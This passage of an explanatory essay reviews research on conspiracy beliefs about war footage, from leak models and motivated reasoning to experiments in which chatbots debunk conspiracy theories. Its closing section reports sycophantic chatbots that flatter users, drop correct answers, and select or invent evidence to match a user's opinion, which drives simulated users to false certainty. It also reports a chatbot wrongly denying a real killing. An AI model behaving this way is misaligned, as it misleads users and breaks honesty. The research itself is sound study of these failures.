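A common answer to theories about huge plots is that somebody would have talked. The physicist David Grimes tried to calculate how soon. The model in Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that one leak by any participant exposes the plot. If N people take part and each has a probability p of leaking in a given year, the chance that nobody leaks that year is (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats the remainder, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as the yearly rate of exposure. The chance L that the plot comes out within t years is then

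L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

where e is about 2.718. To estimate p, Grimes used three real scandals and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The lowest estimate came from the American internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed. With 30,000 people and six years, p is about 4 in a million per person per year. An FBI forensics scandal, with 500 people and the same six years, gave a figure sixty times higher. Grimes used the lowest figure in order to favour the conspirators.

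By Grimes's formula, a plot with 100,000 participants has a 29% chance of being exposed within one year, 81% within five years and 97% within ten. For a faked moon landing, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak as participants and found a 95% chance of exposure within four years.

The model has drawn much criticism. Its sample is three scandals that all came out, and nobody can count the secrets that never did, so it may make plots look more likely to leak than they are. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks his cautious choice of p makes up for it. Hagen also objects to the head counts, because most NASA employees would not have known that a landing was fake, and the number who did might have been a few hundred. He also reports Dentith's argument that the leakers weren't conspirators. Snowden, for example, discovered the surveillance programme and objected to it.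 Hagen adds that they were at least insiders, so they are partly relevant to the model.

Grimes also made a mathematical error. In the curves for plots whose members gradually die, the chance that the plot has been exposed rises and then falls, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. Several statisticians told the magazine Little Atoms that the mathematics was wrong. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids the problem by adding up the risk over time. The error doesn't affect the example with 100,000 people because their number stays constant.

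The model is least useful for ruling out small plots. Ross calculates that, with Grimes's figures, a secret among 100 people has only about a 4% chance of coming out in a century. For a team of ten, the formula gives a 0.04% chance of exposure in ten years. This matters more now that fakes are cheap to make. A convincing fake of a bombed city used to require a set, plus a film crew and extras who could all talk, but now one person with a video generator can produce it in an afternoon. So "somebody would have talked" is no longer a good reason to believe that a particular clip is real.

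The existence of witnesses is a good reason to doubt that all the footage of a war is fake. A few people can make false clips, but someone would also have to silence the witnesses to the real events or fake them too. A city's residents, their relatives abroad and the aid workers never agreed to keep a secret. Some observers would also gain from exposing a fraud. Hagen, citing the sociologist Ted Goertzel, grants that this is a weighty point about the moon landing, which Soviet astronomers tracked. Each side in a war has a strong interest in proving that the other side's footage is fake.

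Even a correct calculation might not persuade a believer because, as Ross observes, it doesn't address the evidence that convinced them. If Martin's belief rests on a soldier whose helmet changes shape, he will want to know why it changes.

### Wanting a video to be fake

So far Martin could be a neutral observer with unusual starting assumptions. He may instead be engaged in motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether he likes its conclusion and not by how strong it is. In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They have to find a justification that would seem reasonable to an impartial observer, and their wishes affect which memories and rules of inference they use to build one. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women.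 Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, while coffee drinking made no such difference among men.

On this account, synthetic media makes motivated reasoning easier because "it could be AI" is now a reasonable-sounding objection to any video. A supporter of the Sudanese army who wanted Hemedti to be dead could dismiss each new video of him without feeling unreasonable.

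In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to rate arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and told them to be even-handed. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on opposing arguments, largely to rebut them, which Taber and Lodge called disconfirmation bias. The politically knowledgeable students were among the most biased.

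Examining a video more closely can produce false evidence that it is fake. If five unrelated oddities, such as a smeared hand or a strange shadow, each appear in 20% of genuine clips, someone who checks a genuine clip for all five has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If Martin goes through unwelcome clips frame by frame and barely glances at welcome ones, he will collect plenty of apparent proof that the unwelcome ones are fake.

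In *Political Deepfakes Are As Credible As Other Fake Media And (Sometimes) Real Media* (2021), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested how more than 5,000 Americans judged political videos. When participants had to tell real clips from deepfakes, party loyalty made a large difference to their accuracy on the real clips but not on the deepfakes. Partisans mostly showed their loyalty by disbelieving embarrassing events that had really happened. Democrats, for example, were much less likely than Republicans to accept a genuine recording in which an open microphone caught Barack Obama talking to the Russian president.

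This could be motivated reasoning, but it could also happen because partisans start with different beliefs, as Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand explain in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Suppose a politician's supporter thinks it 80% likely that a damaging clip is fake, and an opponent thinks it 20% likely. Both watch the clip and find it convincing, judging that it is half as likely to look this way if it is fake as if it is real. The supporter should now be 67% sure that it is fake, and the opponent 11% sure. They still disagree, although both responded to the clip in the same way and neither was swayed by what they wanted to be true. Most experiments on motivated reasoning, including the one with the political clips, can't separate the two explanations.

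*The Fake News Effect*, by Michael Thaler, reports an experiment in which participants answered numerical questions on divisive subjects such as crime and immigration, each giving a figure that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source that was either always right or always wrong then told them either that the true answer was higher than their figure or that it was lower, and they had to judge which kind of source it was. Because they thought both directions equally likely, the message gave them no information about the source's reliability, and a neutral reasoner would trust it equally in either case. But participants trusted the message more when it favoured their own party.

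This is good evidence that people's wishes affect which sources they trust, independently of what they already believe. But it shows a bias, not a refusal to believe unwelcome news. The questions were about statistics, so the effect may be a different size for war footage.

### Inattention as a rival explanation

Pennycook and Rand have also argued that people believe false news mostly because they don't think about it enough. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), 3,446 people judged true and false political headlines and took a test of reflective thinking, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer that people can correct if they stop to think. People who scored higher on the test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever party the headlines favoured. If people used their reasoning to defend their party, high scorers should have been more likely to believe false headlines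 that favoured it.

This seems to conflict with Taber and Lodge's finding that knowledgeable students were more biased, but the two studies measured different things. Rating an argument about gun control is partly a matter of opinion, while many false headlines are implausible to anyone who thinks about them. The results on headlines are also correlations, so some other difference between reflective and unreflective people could explain them.

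Later experiments by Pennycook, Rand and others found that people shared more accurate news after a prompt to think about accuracy. Researchers disagree about how widely this works. A 2022 letter by Steve Rathje and colleagues reported that such prompts have little to no effect on American conservatives.

Inattention can explain why Martin accepted a post claiming that "all of this is AI", since the post is itself misinformation that he may have scrolled past without checking. But it doesn't explain well why he would spend an evening defending the claim.

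### What each account predicts

Suppose an assistant now shows Martin a clip of a bombed street, satellite pictures of the same damage, and photographs that a shop owner took there. The accounts lead to different expectations.

| If Martin's belief rests on | His likely reaction | What could move him further |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of sources | Almost no change if he puts the satellite company and the shop owner in the same camp as the broadcasters | A source he places outside that camp |
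| A self-sealing belief | He adds the satellite company to the plot, and may become surer | Doubt about his original reasons |
| Motivated reasoning | He searches for a flaw and accepts the evidence only if he can't find a plausible one | Making the conclusion less unwelcome |
| A high starting estimate | He moves a little in the right direction | More evidence of the same quality |
| Inattention | He changes his mind fairly easily once he looks | A reason to stop and think |

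Telling these accounts apart requires seeing how Martin responds to repeated evidence, because one small shift in belief fits several of them. Each independent confirmation should bring him closer to the truth if a high starting estimate is the only obstacle, but confirmations after the first should have no further effect if he lumps all sources together. Different accounts can also be true of the same person at different stages, with inattention starting the belief and distrust sustaining it.

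### What corrections have done in experiments

For some years, many researchers feared that evidence would strengthen the false beliefs it was meant to correct. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some participants also read a correction, and the conservatives among them became more convinced that the weapons had existed. This became known as the backfire effect. In 2016, Grimes still wrote that trying to reason with parents firmly opposed to vaccination entrenched their views.

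The backfire effect has mostly failed to replicate. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none reliably triggered it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when those were awkward for their side. Some people may still believe a false claim more strongly after being corrected, but an assistant has no good reason to withhold corrections for fear that they will usually backfire. The result also counts against the idea that most people's political beliefs are self-sealing.

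How well corrections work is a separate question, and researchers disagree about it. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, not successful. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied that this result came from wrongly pooling two different measurements.

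Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their rating rises to 60 after they read a misleading article, then falls to 40 after they read a correction. The first measurement is how much the correction lowered belief, which is 20 points. The second is how much of the misinformation's effect persists, which is also 20 points, because belief started at 20 and is now 40. Chan and Albarracín gave the second measurement a minus sign and averaged it with the first, so their method gives this correction an effect of zero, even though it removed half of the increase caused by the article.

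Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the method in their reply to Butler and colleagues, arguing that debunking should mean removing a false belief, not merely weakening it. They also noted that only 28% of the experiments reported both measurements, so pooling let them use more of the data. Taken alone, corrections had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations in their data, with a margin of error from 0.28 to 0.50. They warned that even this may be an overestimate, because studies in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the published record.

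The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Corrections usually reduce false beliefs about science but rarely remove them. Butler and colleagues are right that "not successful" is a misleading summary of this result. They counted 18 of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis that had used it to claim that corrections don't work, though Chan and Albarracín rechecked the same papers and found only six. But Chan and Albarracín are right that a reader whose belief has dropped from 60 to 40 still believes the claim more than before reading the article.

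The improvement also fades. During the 2020 American election, researchers ran eight experiments on fact-checks with 17,629 people and questioned them again later. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that about 49% of the effect on beliefs remained after a week. After more than two weeks the estimate was 34%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers followed six claims that long, and the effect of the correction clearly lasted for only one of them. The 49% and 34% replace the figures of 66% and 50% that the researchers first reported by mistake.

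The fact-checks also shifted feelings about the people and institutions concerned by less than one point on average, about a thirteenth of their effect on beliefs. Someone who accepts that a video was genuine may therefore still distrust the broadcaster that showed it, and bring that distrust to the next video.

These results apply most directly to Joan. The experiments corrected one claim at a time, and unlike Martin, most participants had no particular reason to think the correction was forged. The corrections were also usually the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot can address the helmet or whatever else convinced a particular person.

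## How chatbot conversations built on evidence reduce conspiracy beliefs

In a debunking dialogue, a chatbot offers counter-evidence to the reasons a person gives for a conspiracy belief. In experiments, these dialogues usually weaken the belief but rarely end it. The same small group of researchers ran most of the experiments, and most participants held narrower beliefs than Martin's.

### How a debunking dialogue works

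*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) introduced the method in two experiments with American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence or events that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence. The participant then rated their belief in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis included only people who had described a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above.

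The participant then had a three-round conversation with the model, which lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The model received the participant's reasons and rating, and an instruction to persuade them "very effectively" that the theory was wrong. Its first message answered those reasons, and the participant could then object, raise something new or agree. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it would try to change their minds. The model couldn't search the web, so its counter-evidence came from what it had learned in training. After the third round, the participant rated the same sentence again.

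About 40% of participants had a similar conversation about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs. This control group is necessary because the experiment selects people with high ratings. Some of those ratings are high by chance and will fall when people rate again, whatever the chatbot writes. If ratings in the control group fall by one point, only the additional fall in the debunking group counts as an effect of the debunking.

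### How far belief fell, and for how long

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more after a debunking dialogue than after an unrelated chat. In the second, which defined "conspiracy theory" for participants and worded the opening question differently, the gap was 12.3 points. The researchers have since corrected the data behind these figures. Belief fell by about a fifth in both experiments. In the first, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory ended up on the disbelieving side of the scale (below 50), compared with 2% of the control group.

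Costello and colleagues also expressed these effects as 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, which is two to three times the 0.39 that Chan and Albarracín found for ordinary corrections. This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage because everyone in the analysis started at 50 or above, so the initial ratings had a standard deviation of only about 15 points. If the ratings had been spread twice as widely, the same fall in points would have been half as many standard deviations, so the falls in points are a better guide to how much people changed.

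The change also lasted. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, they found no significant return towards the old belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if they had all returned to their original ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. By contrast, the election fact-checks in 2020 had lost about half their effect after a week. The researchers suggest that their participants had thought the arguments through instead of responding to a superficial cue. The effect may also have lasted because the conversation addressed participants' reasons for the belief, whereas a reader who accepts a fact-check may keep reasons that it never mentioned.

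The debunking dialogues also slightly reduced belief in other conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, participants' average belief rating for 15 well-known theories fell by about 3 points after the dialogue, and two months later it was still about 2.5 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, people who had discussed their theory were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it.

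To test whether the chatbot had persuaded people with falsehoods, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims in a sample of conversations covering the main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true and one misleading. This is reassuring, but checking claims one by one is a poor way to detect paltering, or misleading someone by selecting true statements. The result also comes from one model discussing mostly well-documented subjects, and a chatbot asked about last night's footage has much less evidence to draw on.

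About 1.2% of participants, roughly 26 people, had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. The chatbot had the same instruction to argue against their belief, but that belief did not fall on average. With so few people, the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the result can't establish that a chatbot told to debunk conspiracy theories leaves true beliefs intact.

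### The errors in the 2024 data

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued a notice warning readers of possible problems in the article. Phelan's notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern*, reports that the researchers' code had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and that an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. Both problems made some of the published figures hard to reproduce.

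The researchers told Science that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. On 29 September 2026 they posted the corrected data in an archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The original article counted 2,190 believers, while the corrected main analysis covers 2,044 who gave ratings both before and after the conversation. The corrected analysis still puts the fall in belief at about 20%, so the figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points are probably close but are best treated as approximate. The archive's notes mention corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, so the researchers have at least prepared the material for a formal correction, but it is unclear whether Science has published one.

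New experiments are more reassuring than a reanalysis because an error in the old data file can't affect data from new participants. Brendan Nyhan, who had reported the backfire effect with Jason Reifler, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, though he gave no figures. The original researchers have also repeated the experiment several times.

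### Which parts of the conversation matter

There are several possible reasons why a conversation with a chatbot might change someone's mind. The person may be responding to the evidence, trusting a machine that seems neutral, or enjoying a patient and friendly listener. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to separate these explanations by removing one ingredient at a time. They ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults in total. The first used GPT-4 and produced these falls in belief:

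| What the researchers changed | Average fall, in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original dialogue) | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
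| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In most of these conversations, it used its first message to ask the participant to think of the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Even the fall of 3.8 points may overstate this approach's effect, since the first experiment had no control group and some of the fall would have happened anyway.

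The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and did include a control group. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the usual dialogue and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat. A third group received only one message, which answered their reasons, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the full effect (margin of error 58% to 101%). Most of the dialogue's effect therefore seems to come from an answer that fits the person's reasons, and less from the back-and-forth.

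The conversations made people less sure of the conspiracy theory itself, not just of a detail. The sentence participants rated often included their own evidence, so someone who gave up one piece of that evidence might lower the rating while still believing in the plot. Costello and colleagues therefore had another group rate a sentence that left the evidence out, and belief fell by 13.3 points. Participants were probably not just trying to please the researchers, either. If they had been, telling them the purpose in advance should have produced a larger fall, but the fall was slightly smaller.

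These comparisons are less conclusive than they look in the table. Each comparison in the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points, which is more than half the effect of the original dialogue. If telling participants about the AI's aim reduced the effect by four points, the experiment would probably have missed it. Costello and colleagues estimated at least a 97% chance, for each of these versions, that it kept at least half the effect. So an assistant that is open about its aim can probably still persuade people, but it may persuade them less. Beliefs fell more on average with short replies, which contained about half as many words and a third fewer claims, but the experiment was also too imprecise to show that shorter replies are better.

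The researchers also used AI models to classify what the chatbot wrote. Belief fell more when its first message contained more factual rebuttal or cited more sources and experts, but not when it contained more rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. Persuaded participants mostly said that facts and logic had changed their minds. Unpersuaded participants complained that the replies lacked depth or evidence, and some thought the AI was biased. These patterns are correlations, and participants who give a clear, checkable reason may be easier both to answer with facts and to persuade. The ordinary replies were already polite, so the results don't mean that courtesy is pointless.

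### Whose beliefs fell less

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. In data that Costello and colleagues pooled from three experiments, each extra point on a seven-point trust scale went with an effect about two points larger. But participants with fairly low trust, one standard deviation below the average, still showed an effect of 10.7 points. In the 2024 experiments, people with less trust in institutions also changed their minds less.

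In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the conversations reduced belief even among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared their theory, with an effect of 7.3 points. The effect was 9.8 points among people who called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world and 14.7 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was smaller for people who said that the counterarguments they had heard before were weak. They may have had better answers ready, or they may be harder to convince by any argument.

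Whether people know the chatbot is a machine seems to matter little. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which participants who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as those who knew it was an AI. So participants were not simply deferring to a computer. However, most people are at least willing to listen to an expert or an AI. A harder test would have participants talk to someone they thought was part of the plot.

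The method has also worked on beliefs tied to politics and group identity. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who thought that fraud had affected the 2020 American election. Their confidence fell more after a dialogue about their own claim than after a bare statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the argument to their values worked about as well as tailoring it to the information they cited. Confidence fell most among those most confident that fraud had occurred, though they also had the most room to fall.

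Another experiment tested the method on 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory, and belief in it fell substantially compared with two control groups. Participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably. This change in attitude is unusual, because the 2020 election fact-checks barely changed feelings about the people and institutions concerned.

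### Theories about events that have just happened

Users in Martin's position are more likely to ask about something that happened this week than about a thoroughly examined event like the moon landing. There may be no fact-check yet, and the facts may still be changing. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking dialogues under these conditions in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

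The first experiment took place in July 2024, 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. The gunman had left no manifesto, and his motive was unknown. Within a week, half of a nationally representative American sample had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it. The second experiment took place in September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Some people called the killing a false-flag operation, meaning an attack carried out so that others get the blame. The analyses covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting and 1,042 with such views about Kirk's death.

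Both events happened after the chatbots' training ended, so the researchers had to supply the facts. Their instructions to the chatbot listed separately what reporters and investigators had confirmed, which rumours they had disproved, and which questions remained open. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot could also search the web. Half the participants discussed their theory with the chatbot, a quarter read a list of 15 facts with sources, and a quarter argued with it about cats and dogs.

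Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. The fact list lowered it by only about one point in each. Both gave people access to much the same information, so providing it was not enough to produce the larger drop. The experiments can't show whether the dialogue worked better because it answered the person's reasons or because people paid more attention to it. The single-message result in *Just the Facts* suggests that answering the reasons mattered a good deal.

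The fall of about 7 points is roughly half the effect that a debunking dialogue had on belief in established theories in the second *Just the Facts* experiment. A shortage of evidence may explain part of this gap. But these experiments also used different models and included people who were only somewhat suspicious, whose suspicion had less room to fall.

The chatbot argued differently when few facts were available. Costello and colleagues classified its sentences by type and compared them with those from dialogues about older theories. In the Trump conversations, the share of sentences that used facts and reasoning was about 10 percentage points lower, and the share that stressed how much was still unknown was 7 points higher. For example, the chatbot might point out that an unexplained security lapse is not evidence that someone planned it. It also asked more open questions and referred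 people to credible sources more often. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in the Kirk conversations the chatbot argued much as it did about older theories, though it put more emphasis on the harm such theories do.

Persuasion without facts hardly worked in *Just the Facts*, but the instructions there ruled out reasoning as well as evidence. The chatbot in the Trump experiment could still show that a conclusion didn't follow. The researchers suggest that new theories may also be easier to weaken because their supporters have little evidence either. Their results show that a chatbot can lower belief without knowing the attacker's motive. Because they did not vary the chatbot's approach, they can't tell whether admitting uncertainty changed people's minds.

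People can learn that the facts are still unclear without accepting the official version. In the Trump experiment, the dialogue did not increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there hardly was one yet. In the Kirk experiment, it raised this trust by about 5 points compared with the chat about pets.

The results on later beliefs were mixed. The researchers surveyed participants again when police found another gunman at one of Trump's properties two months after the first attack. Those who had been through a debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. After Kirk's death, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found no effect of the earlier dialogue. Belief in general conspiracy claims was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer significant after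 adjusting for who had returned to the survey. Both follow-ups asked about other beliefs, so they don't show how long the drop in conspiracy belief about the original event lasted.

In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot also wrongly told people in 34 conversations, about 3% of the debunking dialogues, that Kirk had not been killed, although its instructions described his death in detail. Leaving these conversations out hardly changes the average result, but this error would be serious for someone like Martin, because a chatbot that denies a real killing may leave a person with a worse false belief than the one it was supposed to correct.

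The experiments also don't show how well the method works on people who think an event was staged, because the analysis combined them with people who suspected a cover-up, accomplices or a foreign government. People who think the whole scene was staged may dismiss footage that the others would accept, so the effect on them could be much smaller than the average of about 7 points.

### How much of this applies to Martin

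Participants in these experiments had to name a conspiracy theory, and in the first *Just the Facts* experiment the researchers excluded 1,828 people because they had not described one. Martin would probably have qualified if he thinks that a government fakes the war footage, but probably not if he thinks that thousands of strangers fake it for clicks, because that is not a conspiracy.

The participants were also paid volunteers for an online survey. They didn't know it would be about conspiracy theories, so the sample wasn't limited to people eager to discuss them. But people deeply involved in a conspiracy movement may rarely take such surveys, and payment gives those who do a reason to stay. Even with payment, about 10% of the believers assigned to the debunking dialogue in the Trump experiment left before the final questions, compared with 2% of those who argued about pets. The researchers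 counted the dropouts as unchanged, which is a cautious way to estimate the average. In everyday use, Martin can close the window or ask another chatbot as soon as he reads something he doesn't like.

If he stayed, he would probably leave less certain but still a believer. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the average rating after the usual dialogue was 65.9, between "uncertain" and "probably true". Of the people who started above 50, 23% finished below it, compared with 16.5% in the first experiment. Those are good results for a few minutes of conversation, but an assistant should not expect one good answer to settle the matter, or conclude that a user who still disagrees cannot be persuaded.

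A harder problem is that the dialogues work by supplying evidence, much of which Martin rejects in advance. Costello and colleagues argue that their results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of motivated reasoning, since many firm believers changed their minds when given relevant evidence. That is a fair conclusion about their participants, but most of the facts in a debunking dialogue come from an agency, a laboratory or a newspaper. If Martin believes all of these are involved in faking the footage, more facts from them won't help.

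None of these experiments specifically recruited people who believe that most of what they see is fabricated. The closest comparison is the theory that the moon landing was staged, which implies that all the footage of it is fake. Some conversations in *Just the Facts* were about this theory, and in one the chatbot explained that the American flag stood out from its pole because a rod ran along the top edge. The effect of the dialogues did not differ clearly between theories, but each theory had few participants, so the study could easily have missed a weaker effect on people who believe the landing was staged.

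The flag example also suggests that evidence people can test themselves might still work. Whatever they think of NASA, anyone can hang a towel from a broom handle and see that cloth on a rod stands out without wind. If a soldier's changing helmet convinced Martin that war footage was fake, a chatbot could tell him that video compression can distort moving objects, and suggest that he film one himself and send the clip through the same app. If the edges in his own video also smear, he has seen that compression could explain the helmet, without having to trust a broadcaster. This would remove one of his reasons for doubt but wouldn't prove that the footage is real, and none of the experiments tested this kind of evidence separately.

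The results are even less informative about Leah. The participants' theories were mostly about public events, and they considered the chatbot worth arguing with, whereas Leah may see it as part of the deception. Joan has no theory to debunk. The most useful findings for her are that specific evidence about her clip probably matters more than a long conversation, and that the assistant can inform her without trying to persuade her.

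A study of people like Martin would also need to measure more than their belief in one statement. If a dialogue lowered his rating of "all the footage of this war is AI-generated" from 95 to 60, he might have started judging clips on their merits, or he might just have become more willing to accept any clip, including fakes. To find out which, researchers would have to show him real and fake footage before and after the conversation and check whether his d-prime had risen.

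## How an agreeable chatbot strengthens unfounded beliefs

In the debunking experiments, researchers instructed the chatbots to argue against the user's theory. The assistant on Martin's phone has no such instruction, and its developer has trained it partly on what users like. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal interview carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, David Rand, one of the researchers, said he thinks commercial chatbots are mostly accurate about conspiracy theories. But they are also built to produce replies that people like, and he finds it unclear how far they will correct users instead of praising them.

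### Why chatbots learn to agree

People can't judge every answer a chatbot gives in training, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that score higher. If the second model gives agreement higher scores because people like it, the chatbot learns to agree. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that models changed their answers when users disagreed, and that agreement earned higher ratings in training.

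In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users too much. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy.

Estimates of how often chatbots give in to users depend on what researchers count. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, which found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions. But models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues added an incorrect suggestion, such as "I believe the answer is X", to their questions. Models from seven families agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

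Users tend to reward this behaviour. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated themselves as more intelligent afterwards. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were surer that they were in the right and less willing to reconcile, yet they thought the chatbot was less biased. Training a chatbot on such ratings will make it more sycophantic.

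Some users do notice this, but only later. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who had asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT replied that the user's feelings were "completely justified", but the user later decided that they had been reading too much into things.

### How agreement can mislead an ideal reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether perfect reasoning would protect a user from being misled by a flattering chatbot. They built a mathematical model of a user who starts out 50% confident that a claim is true and updates by Bayes' rule after every reply.

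Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure of the claim voices belief in it 70% of the time and disbelief the rest of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
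4. The user updates, assuming that the reply was impartial.

The variable π is the share of replies that are sycophantic. The chatbot only matches the user's latest opinion and has no goal of convincing the user of anything in particular.

For each level of π, Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It was significantly more common even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level of π.

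### When everything the chatbot says is true

In the model, preventing the chatbot from inventing anything reduces the number of users who end up with false beliefs, but not to the level seen with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that reports only true things can still choose which ones to report.

Suppose Martin gives a 50% chance to the claim that most footage of the war is fabricated, which is false. Each day brings two true news items that bear on the claim, such as a fact-checker exposing a fake or a reporter confirming a clip. In the model, each item has a 40% chance of supporting Martin's suspicion and a 60% chance of counting against it. If the claim were true, those chances would be reversed, so a supporting item has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The first supporting item takes Martin from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. He reaches 99% once he has heard 12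 more supporting items than opposing ones.

An impartial chatbot would give him a supporting item 40% of the time, so he would usually drift towards the truth. A selective one can give him a supporting item whenever at least one of the day's two items supports him. When he voices his suspicion, that is possible 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). When he voices the opposite view, the chatbot reports a supporting item only if it has nothing else, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If b is his current belief, then

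chance that the next item supports the suspicion = 0.64b + 0.16(1 − b)

| Martin's belief that the footage is fabricated | Chance of a supporting item, impartial chatbot | Chance of a supporting item, selective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 69% | 40% | 49% |
| 77% | 40% | 53% |
| 92% | 40% | 60% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% |

The selective chatbot does no harm while a user is 50% sure of the false claim, and it helps a user who already leans towards the truth. But above a tipping point of about 71%, most of what Martin hears supports the false claim, and each supporting item makes him more likely to voice it again. Three more supporting items than opposing ones are enough to take him past that point. With these numbers, about 15% of users who start at 50% would eventually become 99% sure of the false claim, against 0.8% with an impartial chatbot. If only half of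 the replies were selective, the tipping point would be about 92%.

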